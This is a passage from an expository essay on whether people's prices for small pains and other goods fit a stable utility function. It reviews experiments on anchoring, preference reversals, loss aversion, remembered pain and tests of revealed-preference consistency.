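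Experiment 5 included a direct choice between two pains. The experimenter closed a vise on each participant's finger until it began to hurt, then tightened it by another millimetre. Participants chose between 30 seconds of this and 30 seconds of the sound. Among those whose first anchor had been 10 cents, 72 percent chose the sound, compared with 64 percent of those whose first anchor had been 90 cents. That difference could easily be chance, but with only 44 participants, the true difference could be more than 30 percentage points. The observed difference is also in the direction we would expect if a low anchor made the sound seem milder. The result is therefore weak evidence that the anchor does not affect such choices.

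If an anchor changes people's prices but not their choices between pains, no single utility function can produce all the answers. Suppose a person wants 50 cents to put a finger in the vise. After a low anchor they ask for 40 cents to hear the sound, so by their prices the sound is less unpleasant than the vise. After a high anchor they ask for 60 cents, so the sound is more unpleasant. If they make the same choice between sound and vise in both cases, that choice contradicts their prices in one of them.

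An anchor can roughly double the exchange rate between two discomforts that people have just sampled, so the instability isn't due only to people's lack of practice at converting noise into cents. Experiment 6 left money out. Fifty-nine people at Berkeley tasted a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade, a sports drink, and heard a sample of the sound. They then said whether they would rather drink a medium-sized cup of the mixture or hear the sound for a set time. Half were asked about one minute and the rest about three minutes. Next, they all chose between each of three cup sizes and a series of durations from ten seconds to eight minutes, knowing that one of these choices would count. The longest sound they preferred to the drink averaged 82 seconds after the one-minute question and 162 seconds after the three-minute question. In both groups, people tolerated longer sounds to avoid bigger cups.

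### Coherent arbitrariness

Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. People respond sensibly to differences they notice, such as a longer sound or a larger cup, but from a starting level that is partly accidental. Samuel is an extreme case. He prices every injury sixteen times higher on Tuesday than on Monday, but ranks the injuries in the same order on both days.

Their explanation is that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices for a good, not an exact price. A buyer readily accepts a price below the range and refuses one above it. Within the range, almost anything may tip the decision, but the decision then becomes a precedent. Suppose someone would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an average wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If she happens to agree to pay $25 for the average bottle, she will also agree to pay $25 for the rare one, and will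 price it above the average one from then on. Her later answers are consistent with the first because she remembers it and reasons from it.

Someone's choices can pass a consistency test for a utility function even if their first choice was a matter of chance. If they remembered all their earlier choices and accepted transitivity as a rule, they would never violate it. A utility function would then describe their choices correctly, but it would partly reflect which question they were asked first.

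Experiment 5 tested whether the first anchor has the most lasting effect, as the idea of a precedent implies. Participants priced three different but similarly unpleasant sounds, and saw a new anchor before each. One group saw 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other saw the same anchors in reverse. The first group finished at 45 cents and the second at 63, even though the first had just seen 90 cents and the second had just seen 10. This fits the prediction. If people treated anchors as information, the order shouldn't have mattered by the end, and if they simply followed the latest anchor, the first group should have finished higher.

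In answer to the hypothetical question on the first trial, 55 percent of participants said they would listen again for 10 cents and 73 percent said they would for 90 cents, a difference that could be chance in a sample of this size. By the third trial, the figures were 41 and 82 percent. Participants had become more sensitive to the amount of money, as one would expect if they were forming a price rather than recalling one they already had.

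These results don't show that the sound had no price beforehand. People given the 10-cent anchor still asked for far more than 10 cents, and for about as much as people given no anchor. A price that moves only within fixed limits is still stable in a sense, and its usefulness for building a utility function depends on how far apart those limits are.

### Do the results hold up?

Many replications concern a different part of the same paper, Experiment 1. In it, 55 business students considered whether to buy wine, chocolates, a book and computer accessories, each at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay for each item. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. More than 95 percent of the students still valued the keyboard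 above a cordless trackball, a kind of computer mouse.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated this with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and computer-generated random numbers. The original correlations between the number and the price had ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. When 78 students stated what they would pay, the correlations were close to zero for all six goods. When 79 others stated what they would accept to give the goods up, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.21. With simple lotteries in place of goods, no correlation exceeded 0.08 in a sample of 108. They concluded that anchoring is small, but called it real because the average selling price for all six goods was higher among students with numbers in the top fifth than among those with numbers in the bottom fifth.

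The experiment with the sound has been closely replicated once. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, reran Experiment 2 with 116 students in Bologna, using the original recording, the same three anchor conditions and the random-price procedure. The average price was 19.6 cents after the low anchor and 25.2 cents after the high one. This increase of 29 percent, or 0.26 standard deviations, was not statistically significant. In the original, the increase was 50 percent, or about 0.94 standard deviations. Like the original experimenters, they counted every price above 100 cents as 101. Without that adjustment, the two averages were practically equal.

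Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on their blog Data Colada, objected to calling this a failure to replicate because the result was too imprecise to rule out a large effect. The confidence interval runs from a decrease of about 4 cents to an increase of about 15 cents, or 78 percent of the 19.6-cent base. They also pointed out that nearly half the prices in Bologna were 10 cents or less. Prices that low have little room to fall, and rounding to the nearest 5 cents would hide small differences. The effect of duration was also smaller in Bologna, and the anchor mattered about as much relative to duration as it had before.

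This reply is partly persuasive. Maniadis and colleagues themselves urged caution about drawing conclusions from one small experiment, and their main argument was that surprising findings need several independent replications. But an experiment that cannot rule out a large effect gives little evidence for one. In an average of the two sound experiments, weighted by precision, the high anchor raises the price by about 0.6 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.3. About half the weight in that average comes from the original experiment, whose data no longer exist.

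A recent retraction is a further reason to rely mainly on replications by other teams rather than on the original experiments. In September 2026 *Psychological Science* retracted a 2002 paper on deadlines by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, after the Data Colada team published evidence of tampering with its data. It was Ariely's second retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Ariely has said that he isn't sure how the problem with the 2002 data arose. Neither retraction involved the 2003 experiments. In 2013 Simonsohn and colleagues tested the reported results of those experiments for signs of selective publication and found none, but that kind of test assumes the data are genuine.

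Those other teams have mostly studied products. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) ran three new experiments with 392 students and found clear anchoring, with an effect size near the middle of the range from earlier studies. It mattered whether the anchors fell within the range of prices that people plausibly held. This fits the idea that an offer inside a person's range can shift their price, while an offer far outside it is easy to dismiss. The paper also tested several other possible reasons why earlier studies disagreed, including whether the anchor came from a social security number or a computer and whether people took part in a classroom or a laboratory, but none explained the disagreement.

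Yoon and colleagues, however, note that field experiments, in which people really buy things in natural settings, have found weak anchoring effects or none. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) asked a large sample of people whether they would sell a bottle of wine for a transparently random price, and found that this anchor had no effect. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) found a moderate average effect in a meta-analysis of anchoring in both buying and selling prices. One of the three had earlier published two of the most sceptical replications, which makes this result easier to trust.

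The very large effects, in which a random number triples a price, therefore look exceptional. The typical effect is probably moderate and varies a good deal between studies. For small pains, the best independent estimate is the 29 percent from Bologna, with wide uncertainty on both sides. An effect of that size is still too large to ignore, because it would be zero if the exchange rate were stable.

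### The same shock in different company

Other pains and other sums of money seem to affect the price people put on a small pain, as anchors do. A defender of stable prices might say that anchors are artificial and rare in everyday life, but these other influences are common there.

Vlaev, Seymour and colleagues (2009), in *The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering*, gave 34 people small sums of money that they could bid in an auction to avoid electric shocks. How much people would pay to avoid a given shock depended on the shocks they had recently felt. They offered more to avoid a medium shock after mild shocks than after severe ones. Their offers also roughly doubled when the experimenters doubled the sum available for each decision.

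An ordinary utility function predicts that people given a larger allowance will pay only slightly more to avoid a small pain. The person with $50,000 and logarithmic utility from the earlier example would pay just under $20 to avoid a stubbed toe. That price is about 0.04 percent of their wealth, so an extra dollar raises it by 0.04 cents. Doubling the allowance would double the price only if people treated the allowance as all the money they had.

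Slimani, Rainville and Roy (2022), in *The aversive value of pain in human decision-making*, varied the offers instead. Ninety people accepted or declined money in return for electric shocks that ranged from barely painful to the most they could tolerate. The offers were spread evenly from $0 to $5 for one group, evenly from $0 to $10 for another, and unevenly from $0 to $5 for a third. The researchers took the price of a shock to be the offer a person accepted half the time, as Mosteller and Nogee had done with bets. The group with offers up to $10 needed higher offers to accept the same levels of pain.

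Slimani and colleagues also report that the price rose faster than the pain. It followed a quadratic curve, so one more step of pain added more to the price at the upper end of the scale than at the lower end. The price clearly rises with pain, but the evidence for the exact shape of the curve is thin. In eLife's published reviews of an earlier draft, one reviewer noted that the quadratic curve fitted hardly better than a straight line. Their fit scores differed by two points in two of the groups and not at all in the third. Another reviewer pointed out that the strength of the shocks might itself have increased along a curve.

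Relative valuation could explain why the price people put on a pain depends on both recent pains and the available offers. On this view, people can't judge the absolute value of a pain or a sum of money, so they judge each by how it ranks among the others they have in mind, which are mostly recent. Suppose someone accepts a certain shock whenever the offer is in the upper half of those they have been seeing. Their price is $2.50 when offers run from $0 to $5, and $5 when offers run from $0 to $10. People would also accept less money for a medium shock when the other shocks are severe than when they are mild, because it seems less bad by comparison. An anchor could work similarly, by giving people a number to compare with when they have few others.

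If people valued things only relative to the offers they had seen, their prices would rise in full proportion to the range of offers, and everyday rankings would be hard to explain. Someone who had been offered a tenth of a cent all morning would accept a cent for a stubbed toe. More plausibly, people combine a rough sense of what money can buy with a comparison to the available offers. Someone who gave equal weight to a fixed price of $2.50 and to the midpoint of the offers would ask for $2.50 in the first group and $3.75 in the second.

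Slimani's result has another possible explanation, in which people's values don't change. An eLife reviewer raised the possibility that people can bear only so many shocks in one experiment. If so, they should accept only the best-paid ones. Someone willing to bear a quarter of the shocks on offer does best to take offers above $3.75 when the range ends at $5, and above $7.50 when it ends at $10. Their apparent price per shock doubles, but they are maximizing the same utility function, in which each further shock is harder to bear. An experiment could rule this out by carrying out only one randomly chosen decision per person, so that shocks never accumulate.

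### Why prices can still measure pain

Garagnani, Schweinhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, used that safeguard for a different purpose in three studies with 330 people in Zurich. Doctors usually measure pain by asking patients to rate it from zero to ten, but people may give different ratings to the same pain. The researchers wanted to know whether prices would measure pain better.

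Each participant felt one painful stimulus and rated it on three standard scales. They then chose repeatedly between 10 Swiss francs without pain and a larger sum with the same pain again. Someone who turned down 17.50 francs with pain but accepted 20 had a price of 10 francs, the difference between 20 and the 10 offered without pain. Every participant answered the questions once as an ordered list and once in random order. At the end, the computer picked one of the choices and carried it out.

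In the first study, a random half of the participants received a weak electric shock and the others a strong one. The average price was 5.59 francs for the weak shock and 16.43 for the strong one, a difference of 1.72 standard deviations. On the ordinary zero-to-ten rating, the groups differed by only 0.45 standard deviations. In the second study, participants felt five seconds of heat at either 48 or 50 degrees Celsius. The average price was 4.53 francs at 48 degrees and 18.11 at 50.

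The third study tested pain relief. Everyone felt the hotter stimulus, but half had received a numbing cream and half an identical-looking placebo, and neither they nor the experimenter knew which. The price was 5.19 francs with the numbing cream and 20.66 with the placebo. The pain ratings showed the opposite pattern, as people who had received the real cream reported more pain. Garagnani and colleagues suggest that people who expected to feel nothing and then felt some pain exaggerated it. Nearly everyone given the real cream believed it was the placebo. Whatever the cause, it affected the ratings and not the prices.

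These results make it hard to believe that people simply improvise prices for pain. Prices differed between the groups that felt 48 degrees and 50 degrees, even though each person felt only one of the two, so the prices must contain a good deal of information about the pain. Prices were also similar across studies. The 50-degree group in the second study and the placebo group in the third were different people who received the same stimulus, and the difference between their average prices, 18.11 and 20.66 francs, is small enough to be due to chance.

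The conflict with the earlier experiments is smaller than it looks, because all of these participants worked through the same amounts of money. Suppose that a person's stated price is c × v, where v depends on the pain and c on the setting, including any anchor and the range of offers. If a mild pain has a v of $10 and a worse one a v of $20, their prices are $10 and $20 when c is 1, and $15 and $30 when c is 1.5. Prices order the pains correctly within each setting, and the worse pain always costs twice as much. They mislead only when compared between settings, where the same mild pain can seem worse at $15 than at $10. Garagnani and colleagues kept the setting fixed and assigned people to groups at random, so c was about the same on average for each group and the difference in v showed clearly. Ariely and colleagues varied the setting for the same sounds, so they saw the difference in c.

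The formula is a simplification. In the auction, the anchor changed the ratios between prices as well as their level, and in Vlaev's experiment the price of a shock depended on the other shocks around it. The formula also describes averages better than individuals. Prices from the ordered list ranged from 10 to 25 francs for the strong electric shock, and from 0 to 30 francs for the hotter stimulus in the second study. Carlos Alós-Ferrer, one of the researchers, acknowledged in Lancaster University's *How much does it hurt?* that different people will put different prices on the same pain. This variation is acceptable in a clinical trial, which compares groups. A utility function for one person requires that person's own price, and no participants in these experiments returned a week later to price the same pain again.

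The studies came closest to such a retest by measuring each person's price twice in one session, once with the ordered list and once with the random-order questions. Across people, the correlations between the two prices were 0.60, 0.83 and 0.91 in the three studies. These figures may overstate how stable each person's price is, because each combines a group with strong pain and a group with weak pain. Two measures that only told the groups apart would also be correlated.

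This suggests that the price of a stubbed toe varies within limits. If people price a stubbed toe as they price sounds and shocks, someone who asks for $20 in one setting might ask for $26 after seeing a high number, based on the estimate from Bologna, or about $40 if they react to the sums around them as strongly as Vlaev's participants did. One cent and $1,000 are far outside that range, so the person would still refuse the first and accept the second. They might accept or refuse $30, depending on which other sums they had been thinking about.

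## Does the answer change with how the question is put?

To learn how someone ranks two options, a researcher can ask them to choose one, price each, or rate how attractive each is. If a single utility function produces the person's answers, all three methods should give the same ranking. Decision theorists call this requirement procedure invariance. If it fails, a utility function based on someone's prices will mispredict their choices, and it isn't obvious whether the function should match the prices or the choices.

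In the Zurich study of pain relief, the numbing cream and the placebo ranked in opposite orders by price and by rating. Each person felt only one of the two conditions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but individuals have done so in experiments with bets.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of bets with nearly equal average payouts. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, for an average payout of $3.95. The long shot had a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94.

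In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In 42.5 percent of cases, they had chosen the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. The opposite mismatch occurred in 3 percent.

Random errors can't explain such lopsided figures. Lichtenstein and Slovic modelled people who have one true preference in each pair but make errors at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. No combination of preferences and error rates fitted the data, and in the closest version of the model, the two mismatches would be equally common. The students didn't seem to be indifferent either. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. When they chose the safer bet, their ratings averaged 3.10 if their later prices contradicted the choice and 3.06 if the prices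 agreed with it.

A second experiment, with 49 pairs, pointed to a cause. Possible losses affected only people's choices, and the size of the prizes affected only the prices they named. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people naming a price start from the prize, which is already in dollars, and lower it to allow for the odds and the possible loss, but usually by too little. This barely affects the price of the safer bet, because a 99 percent chance of $4 is worth nearly $4, but it greatly inflates the price of a long shot. Someone choosing between two bets can compare their odds and losses directly, and has no reason to start from the prize.

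In a third experiment, 14 students played for real winnings of up to $8. They answered every question three times, and heard their first two answers before giving the last. Eleven still reversed at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with a student who had chosen the safer bet all three times. The safer bet offered a 35-in-36 chance of winning 400 points, and the long shot an 11-in-36 chance of winning 1,600. He priced the safer bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. He explained that he had about a one-in-three chance of winning the long shot, and that 550 is about a third of 1,600. His arithmetic was roughly right, but he left out the 25-in-36 chance of losing 150 points, which brings the long shot's average payout down to 385.

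Taken at face value, his answers are circular, like Ruth's preferences about sugar. He values the long shot at 550 points and the safer bet at only 400, yet he prefers the safer bet. The interviewer showed him how he could lose points this way. If he buys the long shot for 550 points, swaps it for the safer bet and sells that for 401, he ends up with no bet and 149 fewer points.

But his preferences may not be circular, because he may have overpriced the long shot at 550. Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1990 by offering people a sure sum between their two prices as well, such as 500 points for this student. If his preferences were circular, he would take the long shot over 500 points, and 500 points over the safer bet. If he had only overpriced the long shot, he would take the 500 points over it. They attributed about two-thirds of reversals to overpriced long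 shots alone and only about a tenth to circular preferences. These results favor building a utility function from choices rather than from prices.

### Do incentives remove the reversals?

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the effect did not apply to economics. They suspected, among other things, that people don't think hard about imaginary bets and that students distrust psychologists. They paid one group a flat fee and let another play for money under the random-price procedure. When people in the flat-fee group had chosen the safer bet, they priced the long shot higher 56 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent in the group playing for money.

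Incentives barely changed how common these reversals were, which made up 27 percent of all choices without incentives and 25 percent with them. Economists often cite the earlier percentages as evidence that incentives made the reversals worse, but those are shares of the choices in favour of the safer bet, which the group with incentives chose less often, 99 times compared with 127. The result still surprised the two economists, who had expected the reversals to disappear.

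Gambling experience doesn't remove the effect either. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including with bets that lose money on average (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

### Selling prices and buying prices

Lichtenstein and Slovic's students also priced bets very differently as sellers and as buyers. In the first experiment, their selling prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 more than the bets' expected payout. In the second, other students named the most they would pay, which averaged 4 cents less than the expected payout. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different bets, but later experiments found similar gaps when buyers and sellers priced the same object.

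In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to some students and asked how much they would sell the mugs for. The median price was $7.12. Students without a mug would pay a median of $2.87 for one. A third group could choose between a mug and a sum of money, and these students valued the mug at $3.12. Owners and choosers would both go home with either a mug or money, yet the owners asked for more than twice as much, apparently because they saw parting with the mug as a loss.

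Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, would explain this. On this theory, people judge outcomes as changes from a reference point, which is usually their current situation. Camerer reports that modest losses are about twice as unpleasant as gains of the same size are pleasant.

Loss aversion can make the price someone demands to accept a small harm much higher than the price they would pay to avoid it. Suppose escaping a stubbed toe is as good for someone as gaining $10, and losses count double. If they start with an uninjured toe and no money, stubbing it counts as a loss of 20, so they need at least $20 to accept it. If they are about to stub a toe unless they pay, escaping it is a gain of 10, but each dollar they pay counts as 2, so they will pay at most $5. The first price is four times the second, although the person's opinion of stubbed toes hasn't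 changed. For the person with logarithmic utility from the first section, the two prices differed by less than a cent.

Whether someone accepts a deal can depend on the status quo, even when the deal is the same. Suppose the offer is $12 for stubbing a toe, avoiding the stub is worth $10, and losses count twice as much as gains. Someone who hasn't agreed compares a gain of 12 with a loss of 20, and refuses. Someone who has already agreed, but can still cancel, compares a loss of 24 from returning the money with a gain of 10 from saving the toe, and keeps the deal. In general, if h is the value of avoiding the harm and losses count λ times as much as gains, the person keeps whatever they start with for any offer between h/λ and λh, which here is $5 to $20. Offers of one cent and $1,000 are far outside that range, so the two rankings in the toe example don't depend on the starting point.

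Someone who believes in stable values can point out that h and λ are both constant here, and that a researcher could recover h by taking the square root of $20 × $5, which is $10. This regularity would be useful if it held for actual people, but it would require a utility function that assigns values to changes. No ordinary utility function over final situations could produce both answers, because a sore toe and $12 would be better or worse than an uninjured toe depending on where the person started.

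### Do people misunderstand the task?

Some economists think the gap between selling and buying prices comes mostly from confusion. People are used to haggling, where it helps sellers to start high and buyers to start low, and they may carry this habit into experiments where it only hurts them. In 2005, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler trained participants in the random-price procedure, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous. Under these conditions, sellers asked no more for a mug than buyers would pay.

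In 2011 Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden repeated the experiment and also found no gap for mugs, but they did find one for lotteries that participants priced under the same procedures and after the same training. If confusion were the whole explanation, the training should have closed both gaps. The training may also have changed how participants thought about the mugs, for example by making them feel less like owners. In that case, the lack of a gap for mugs wouldn't count against loss aversion.

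So confusion probably explains some of the gap, and how much seems to depend on the good. It is a plausible explanation for a stubbed toe, because people have a lot of experience of minor pain but almost none of being paid to endure it. Someone who says "$20" may be starting a negotiation rather than stating the least they would accept.

### Is a poetry reading good or bad?

Loss aversion and haggling affect the size of a price. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005), the wording of a question affected whether people treated an experience as a good or a harm. The title refers to Mark Twain's character, who persuades his friends to pay him for the chance to whitewash a fence.

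In one experiment, 146 Berkeley students learned that Ariely, their professor, would read from Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass* for 15 minutes. Half were asked whether they would hypothetically pay $2 to attend, and 3 percent of them said yes. The other half were asked whether they would attend if they were paid $2, and 59 percent said yes. All then learned that the reading would be free. Of the students first asked about paying, 35 percent wanted to attend, compared with 8 percent of those first asked about being paid.

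Students might have taken the first question as a hint about the quality of the reading, since nobody expects to be paid to attend a good one. A later experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was designed to rule this out. Ariely first read aloud for about a minute. Students whose social security number ended in an odd digit then said whether they would attend if paid that many dollars, while those with an even digit said whether they would pay that many to attend. Both questions were on the same page, so everyone could see that chance had decided which one they answered. All the students then considered the same list of 21 offers, from receiving $10 to paying $10. Only 9 percent of those first asked about being paid would attend for free, compared with 49 percent of those first asked about paying.

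If the first question never pushed anyone in the opposite direction, these figures suggest that about 9 percent would have attended for free whichever question they answered, 51 percent would have stayed away either way, and the remaining 40 percent had no settled view and would have gone or not depending on the question. With only 81 participants, these shares are imprecise. The average student in both groups regarded the reading as a harm, but wanted $4.46 to attend after one question and $1.13 after the other.

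Ariely and colleagues conclude that people may not know whether an experience is good or bad even after they have sampled it. Loss aversion suggests a less radical explanation. Someone who has just imagined receiving $5 to attend a Whitman reading may treat that payment as the reference point, so attending for free feels like losing $5. They could then stay away even if they have a definite opinion of Whitman.

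The researchers deliberately chose an ambiguous experience, and they accept that other experiences are clearly good or bad. A poetry reading combines the pleasure of the verse with boredom and the embarrassment of watching one's professor perform. The researchers mention a vacation with quiet hours on the beach and screaming children as a similar case. Some pains are also ambiguous because they are part of something people enjoy, such as a cold swim or a very hot curry. A stubbed toe comes with nothing enjoyable, so it is hard to imagine a wording that would make 40 percent of people willing to stub a toe for nothing.

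A stubbed toe combined with $20, however, is a mixture of good and bad, and to find the price, a researcher needs to know whether the package is worth having. The package is clearly good with $1,000 and clearly bad with one cent. At amounts in between, it may be about as ambiguous as the poetry reading, and a first question that presents it as an opportunity or as a nuisance could change the answer.

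### Can people discover their preferences?

In 1996 Plott proposed a more general defence of stable preferences, the discovered-preference hypothesis. On this view, people have stable preferences but must learn what they are. Their first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive. With practice, incentives and feedback about the consequences, their choices come to fit their underlying preferences. Reversals and gaps between buying and selling prices would then be mistakes due to inexperience.

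Camerer writes that people asked to value an unfamiliar good, such as clean air, try to work out the answer as if guessing the distance to the moon. He means that they construct their preferences. But the moon is at a definite distance, and people's guesses would improve if they could measure it. Plott claims that preferences are also definite, and that people's guesses about them can improve too.

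Some evidence fits the hypothesis well. *Preference Discovery* describes experiments by Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker on violations of expected utility like the $3,000 and $4,000 example in the first section. The violations stayed as common when people only repeated their choices, but decreased when people saw the outcome after each choice. Feedback therefore seems to matter more than repetition, which could explain why Lichtenstein and Slovic's students kept reversing their preferences after three rounds without feedback.

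Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied incentives, repetition and feedback in markets and individual decisions. In their repeated auctions, people's prices came to agree better with their choices, and the usual excess of overpriced long shots faded within five rounds. Don Coursey, John Hovis and William Schulze had found something similar in 1987 using a very bitter liquid. People at first demanded far more to taste it than others would pay to avoid it, but over repeated auctions their demands fell much closer to what the others were paying.

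These results show that practice makes answers more consistent, but people can become consistent without discovering a value they already held. Someone who keeps losing money because his prices and choices don't match can change either one. The student with the two bets could lower his price for the long shot or start choosing it, and he couldn't tell from his losses which answer was the mistake. In an auction, people also see what others bid and may copy them. If everyone in Ariely's auctions for the annoying sound had been discovering an underlying price, the bids of the two anchor groups should have converged, but they didn't.

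Experience also corrects some errors better than others. Someone who underestimates how bad a stubbed toe is will accept a low offer, feel the pain and ask for more next time, but someone who overestimates it will refuse every reasonable offer and never find out. The same applies to a food that a person wrongly expects to dislike. Some people's prices could therefore stay wrong while looking stable to a researcher.

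The hypothesis therefore depends on where people's prices end up, not just on whether they become consistent. A good test would start similar people at different prices, give them the same long experience, and see whether their prices converge. The nine trials with the annoying sound were a short version of this test, and the gap between the two anchor groups persisted. It might have closed after ninety trials, but few people will ever put a price on the same everyday discomfort that many times.

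### Choosing the longer pain

The hypothesis also assumes that people learn from an experience what it was like. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports a test of this assumption. Participants held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the experimenters gradually warmed it to 15 °C. The extra 30 seconds were still painful, though less so for most people. When participants then chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the longer one.

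The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one, plus more. Suppose the pain was 8 out of 10 for the first minute of both trials and 6 for the long trial's extra half-minute. Multiplying each level by its duration in seconds gives 8 × 60 = 480 for the short trial and 480 + 6 × 30 = 660 for the long one. But people seem to remember a painful episode mostly by its worst moment and its end, with little regard for how long it lasted. The average of those two is 8 for the short trial and (8 + 6) / 2 = 7 for the long one, so people would remember the long trial as milder.

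Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, distinguish two senses of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choice, which is what utility functions in economics represent. Experienced utility is how good or bad the experience feels, which is closer to what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by the word. A person can report experienced utility moment by moment or by looking back on the whole episode, and the two reports may disagree. In the cold-water experiment, people's choices followed their memory of the episode rather than the sum of its moments.

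Preferring the longer trial could be coherent, since someone might accept an extra half a minute of moderate pain in exchange for a milder memory. But that probably isn't why most participants preferred it. If an experimenter had told them that the longer trial was the shorter one plus 30 more seconds of pain, most would presumably have chosen the shorter one. If so, the same person would rank the two trials one way from memory and the opposite way from a description, which is another failure of procedure invariance.

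These participants are a problem for Plott's hypothesis because they already had all the experience they could need. They had felt both pains in their own hands minutes earlier and had to live with the consequences of their choice. More practice might not help, because each further trial would leave the same kind of memory. Camerer makes the related point that nearly every choice involves a forecast of how something will feel later, and there is no reason to assume that forecasts based on memory are unbiased.

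The pain of a stubbed toe is sharp at first and then fades, so people who price it from memory may largely ignore whether it lasts two minutes or twenty. Their price could be the same every week and still be a poor measure of how much pain they feel. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks what doctors should do in a similar case. Suppose a doctor can add a milder but still painful stretch to the end of a painful procedure, and the patient will then judge the whole episode less bad. The patient may well ask for the longer procedure next time, despite the extra pain. A utility function based on the patient's choices would favour the longer procedure, while one based on the pain felt at the time would favour the shorter one.

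## Do choices across similar cases fit together?

People often contradict themselves when a researcher switches from asking for choices to asking for prices. They are much more consistent when the kind of question stays the same and only the terms of the trade-off change. Economists test this by giving a person a series of budgets and checking whether one utility function could have produced all their choices. Many people's choices fit one exactly, and most of the rest come fairly close.

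### How two purchases can contradict each other

Suppose Clara spends $10 a week on whole apples and oranges. In the first week, apples cost $1 each and oranges $2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. In the second week, apples cost $2 each and oranges $1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 oranges.

In the first week, 4 apples and 2 oranges would have cost only $8. Clara could have bought them and spent the other $2 on an extra orange, so her choice of 2 apples and 4 oranges shows that she preferred that bundle. In the second week, 2 apples and 4 oranges would have cost $8, so her choice of 4 apples and 2 oranges shows the opposite preference. No utility function that gives more fruit a higher number can produce both purchases, because each bundle would need a higher number than the other.

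Clara has violated the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Someone who chooses A when they could have afforded B shows that A is at least as good to them as B. If B would have left them money to spare, they show that A is strictly better, provided that they always want more of something. Someone who shows that A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also shows indirectly, through a chain, that A is at least as good as C. If someone's choices show, directly or through a chain, that A is at least as good as B, GARP requires that none of their choices directly shows that B is strictly better.

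In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices from budgets satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced them. "Well-behaved" means that the function has no sudden jumps, rises with the amount of each good and never ranks a mixture of two equally good bundles below either one. It is easy to see why choices produced by such a function satisfy GARP. If a person always picks the affordable option with the highest utility, each step in a chain of choices leads to an option with equal or lower utility, so the chain can't lead back up to a higher one. The converse is more surprising. If a researcher finds no contradiction in the choices, they can always construct a suitable function.

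Suppose Clara had instead bought 4 apples and 3 oranges in the first week, and 3 apples and 4 oranges in the second. Each bundle would have cost $11 in the other week, which was more than she could afford, so her choices don't contradict each other. One utility function that fits them scores each bundle by its cost in dollars in whichever week it is cheaper. Both of her purchases score 10, and nothing she could afford in either week scores more. A function that counts only pairs of one apple and one orange also fits. If she lost an orange from her first purchase, two more apples would make up for it under the first function, but no number of apples would under the second. Clara's choices are coherent, but they barely constrain her exchange rate between apples and oranges. Choices from more budgets would narrow the range.

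Since a single slip can violate GARP, researchers usually report a score between 0 and 1, which Afriat also devised. They shrink every budget by the same proportion until no contradiction remains, and the score is the fraction of each budget that is left. In Clara's original purchases, the bundle she passed over would have cost $8 out of $10 each time. With both budgets shrunk to $8, that bundle would no longer leave money to spare and the contradiction disappears, so her score is 0.8. A score of 1 means that there is no contradiction, or only one that the slightest cut to the budgets would remove.

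### Tests with gifts, groceries and gambles

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) tested whether generosity is consistent in this sense by having 176 economics students divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous recipient. Each student did this under 8 or 11 budgets. In one budget, the student had 60 tokens, each worth 10 cents to the student or 20 cents to the recipient. Only 18 students violated GARP, and only three scored below 0.95. If they had divided the tokens at random, 78 percent would have violated GARP with 8 budgets and 95 percent with 11.

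Seventy-six of the students followed one of three simple rules exactly. Forty always kept everything, 25 always made the two payouts equal, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever would get more money for them. With the 60 tokens, the first rule would give the student $6 and the recipient nothing, the second would give them $4 each, and the third would give the recipient $12 and the student nothing. Anyone who sticks to one of these rules satisfies GARP without having to weigh anything. The other 100 students didn't fit any of the rules exactly, but 82 of them still had no violations.

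Results for ordinary goods vary more, as Andreoni and Miller's summary of earlier experiments shows. Aurelio Mattei found inconsistent choices in 30 to 50 percent of participants who chose among eight goods under 20 budgets. Reinhard Sippel found them in most participants, who chose among goods ranging from Coca-Cola to video games. William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Timothy Berry gave children budgets for chips and juice, and found that those in sixth grade and above were largely consistent.

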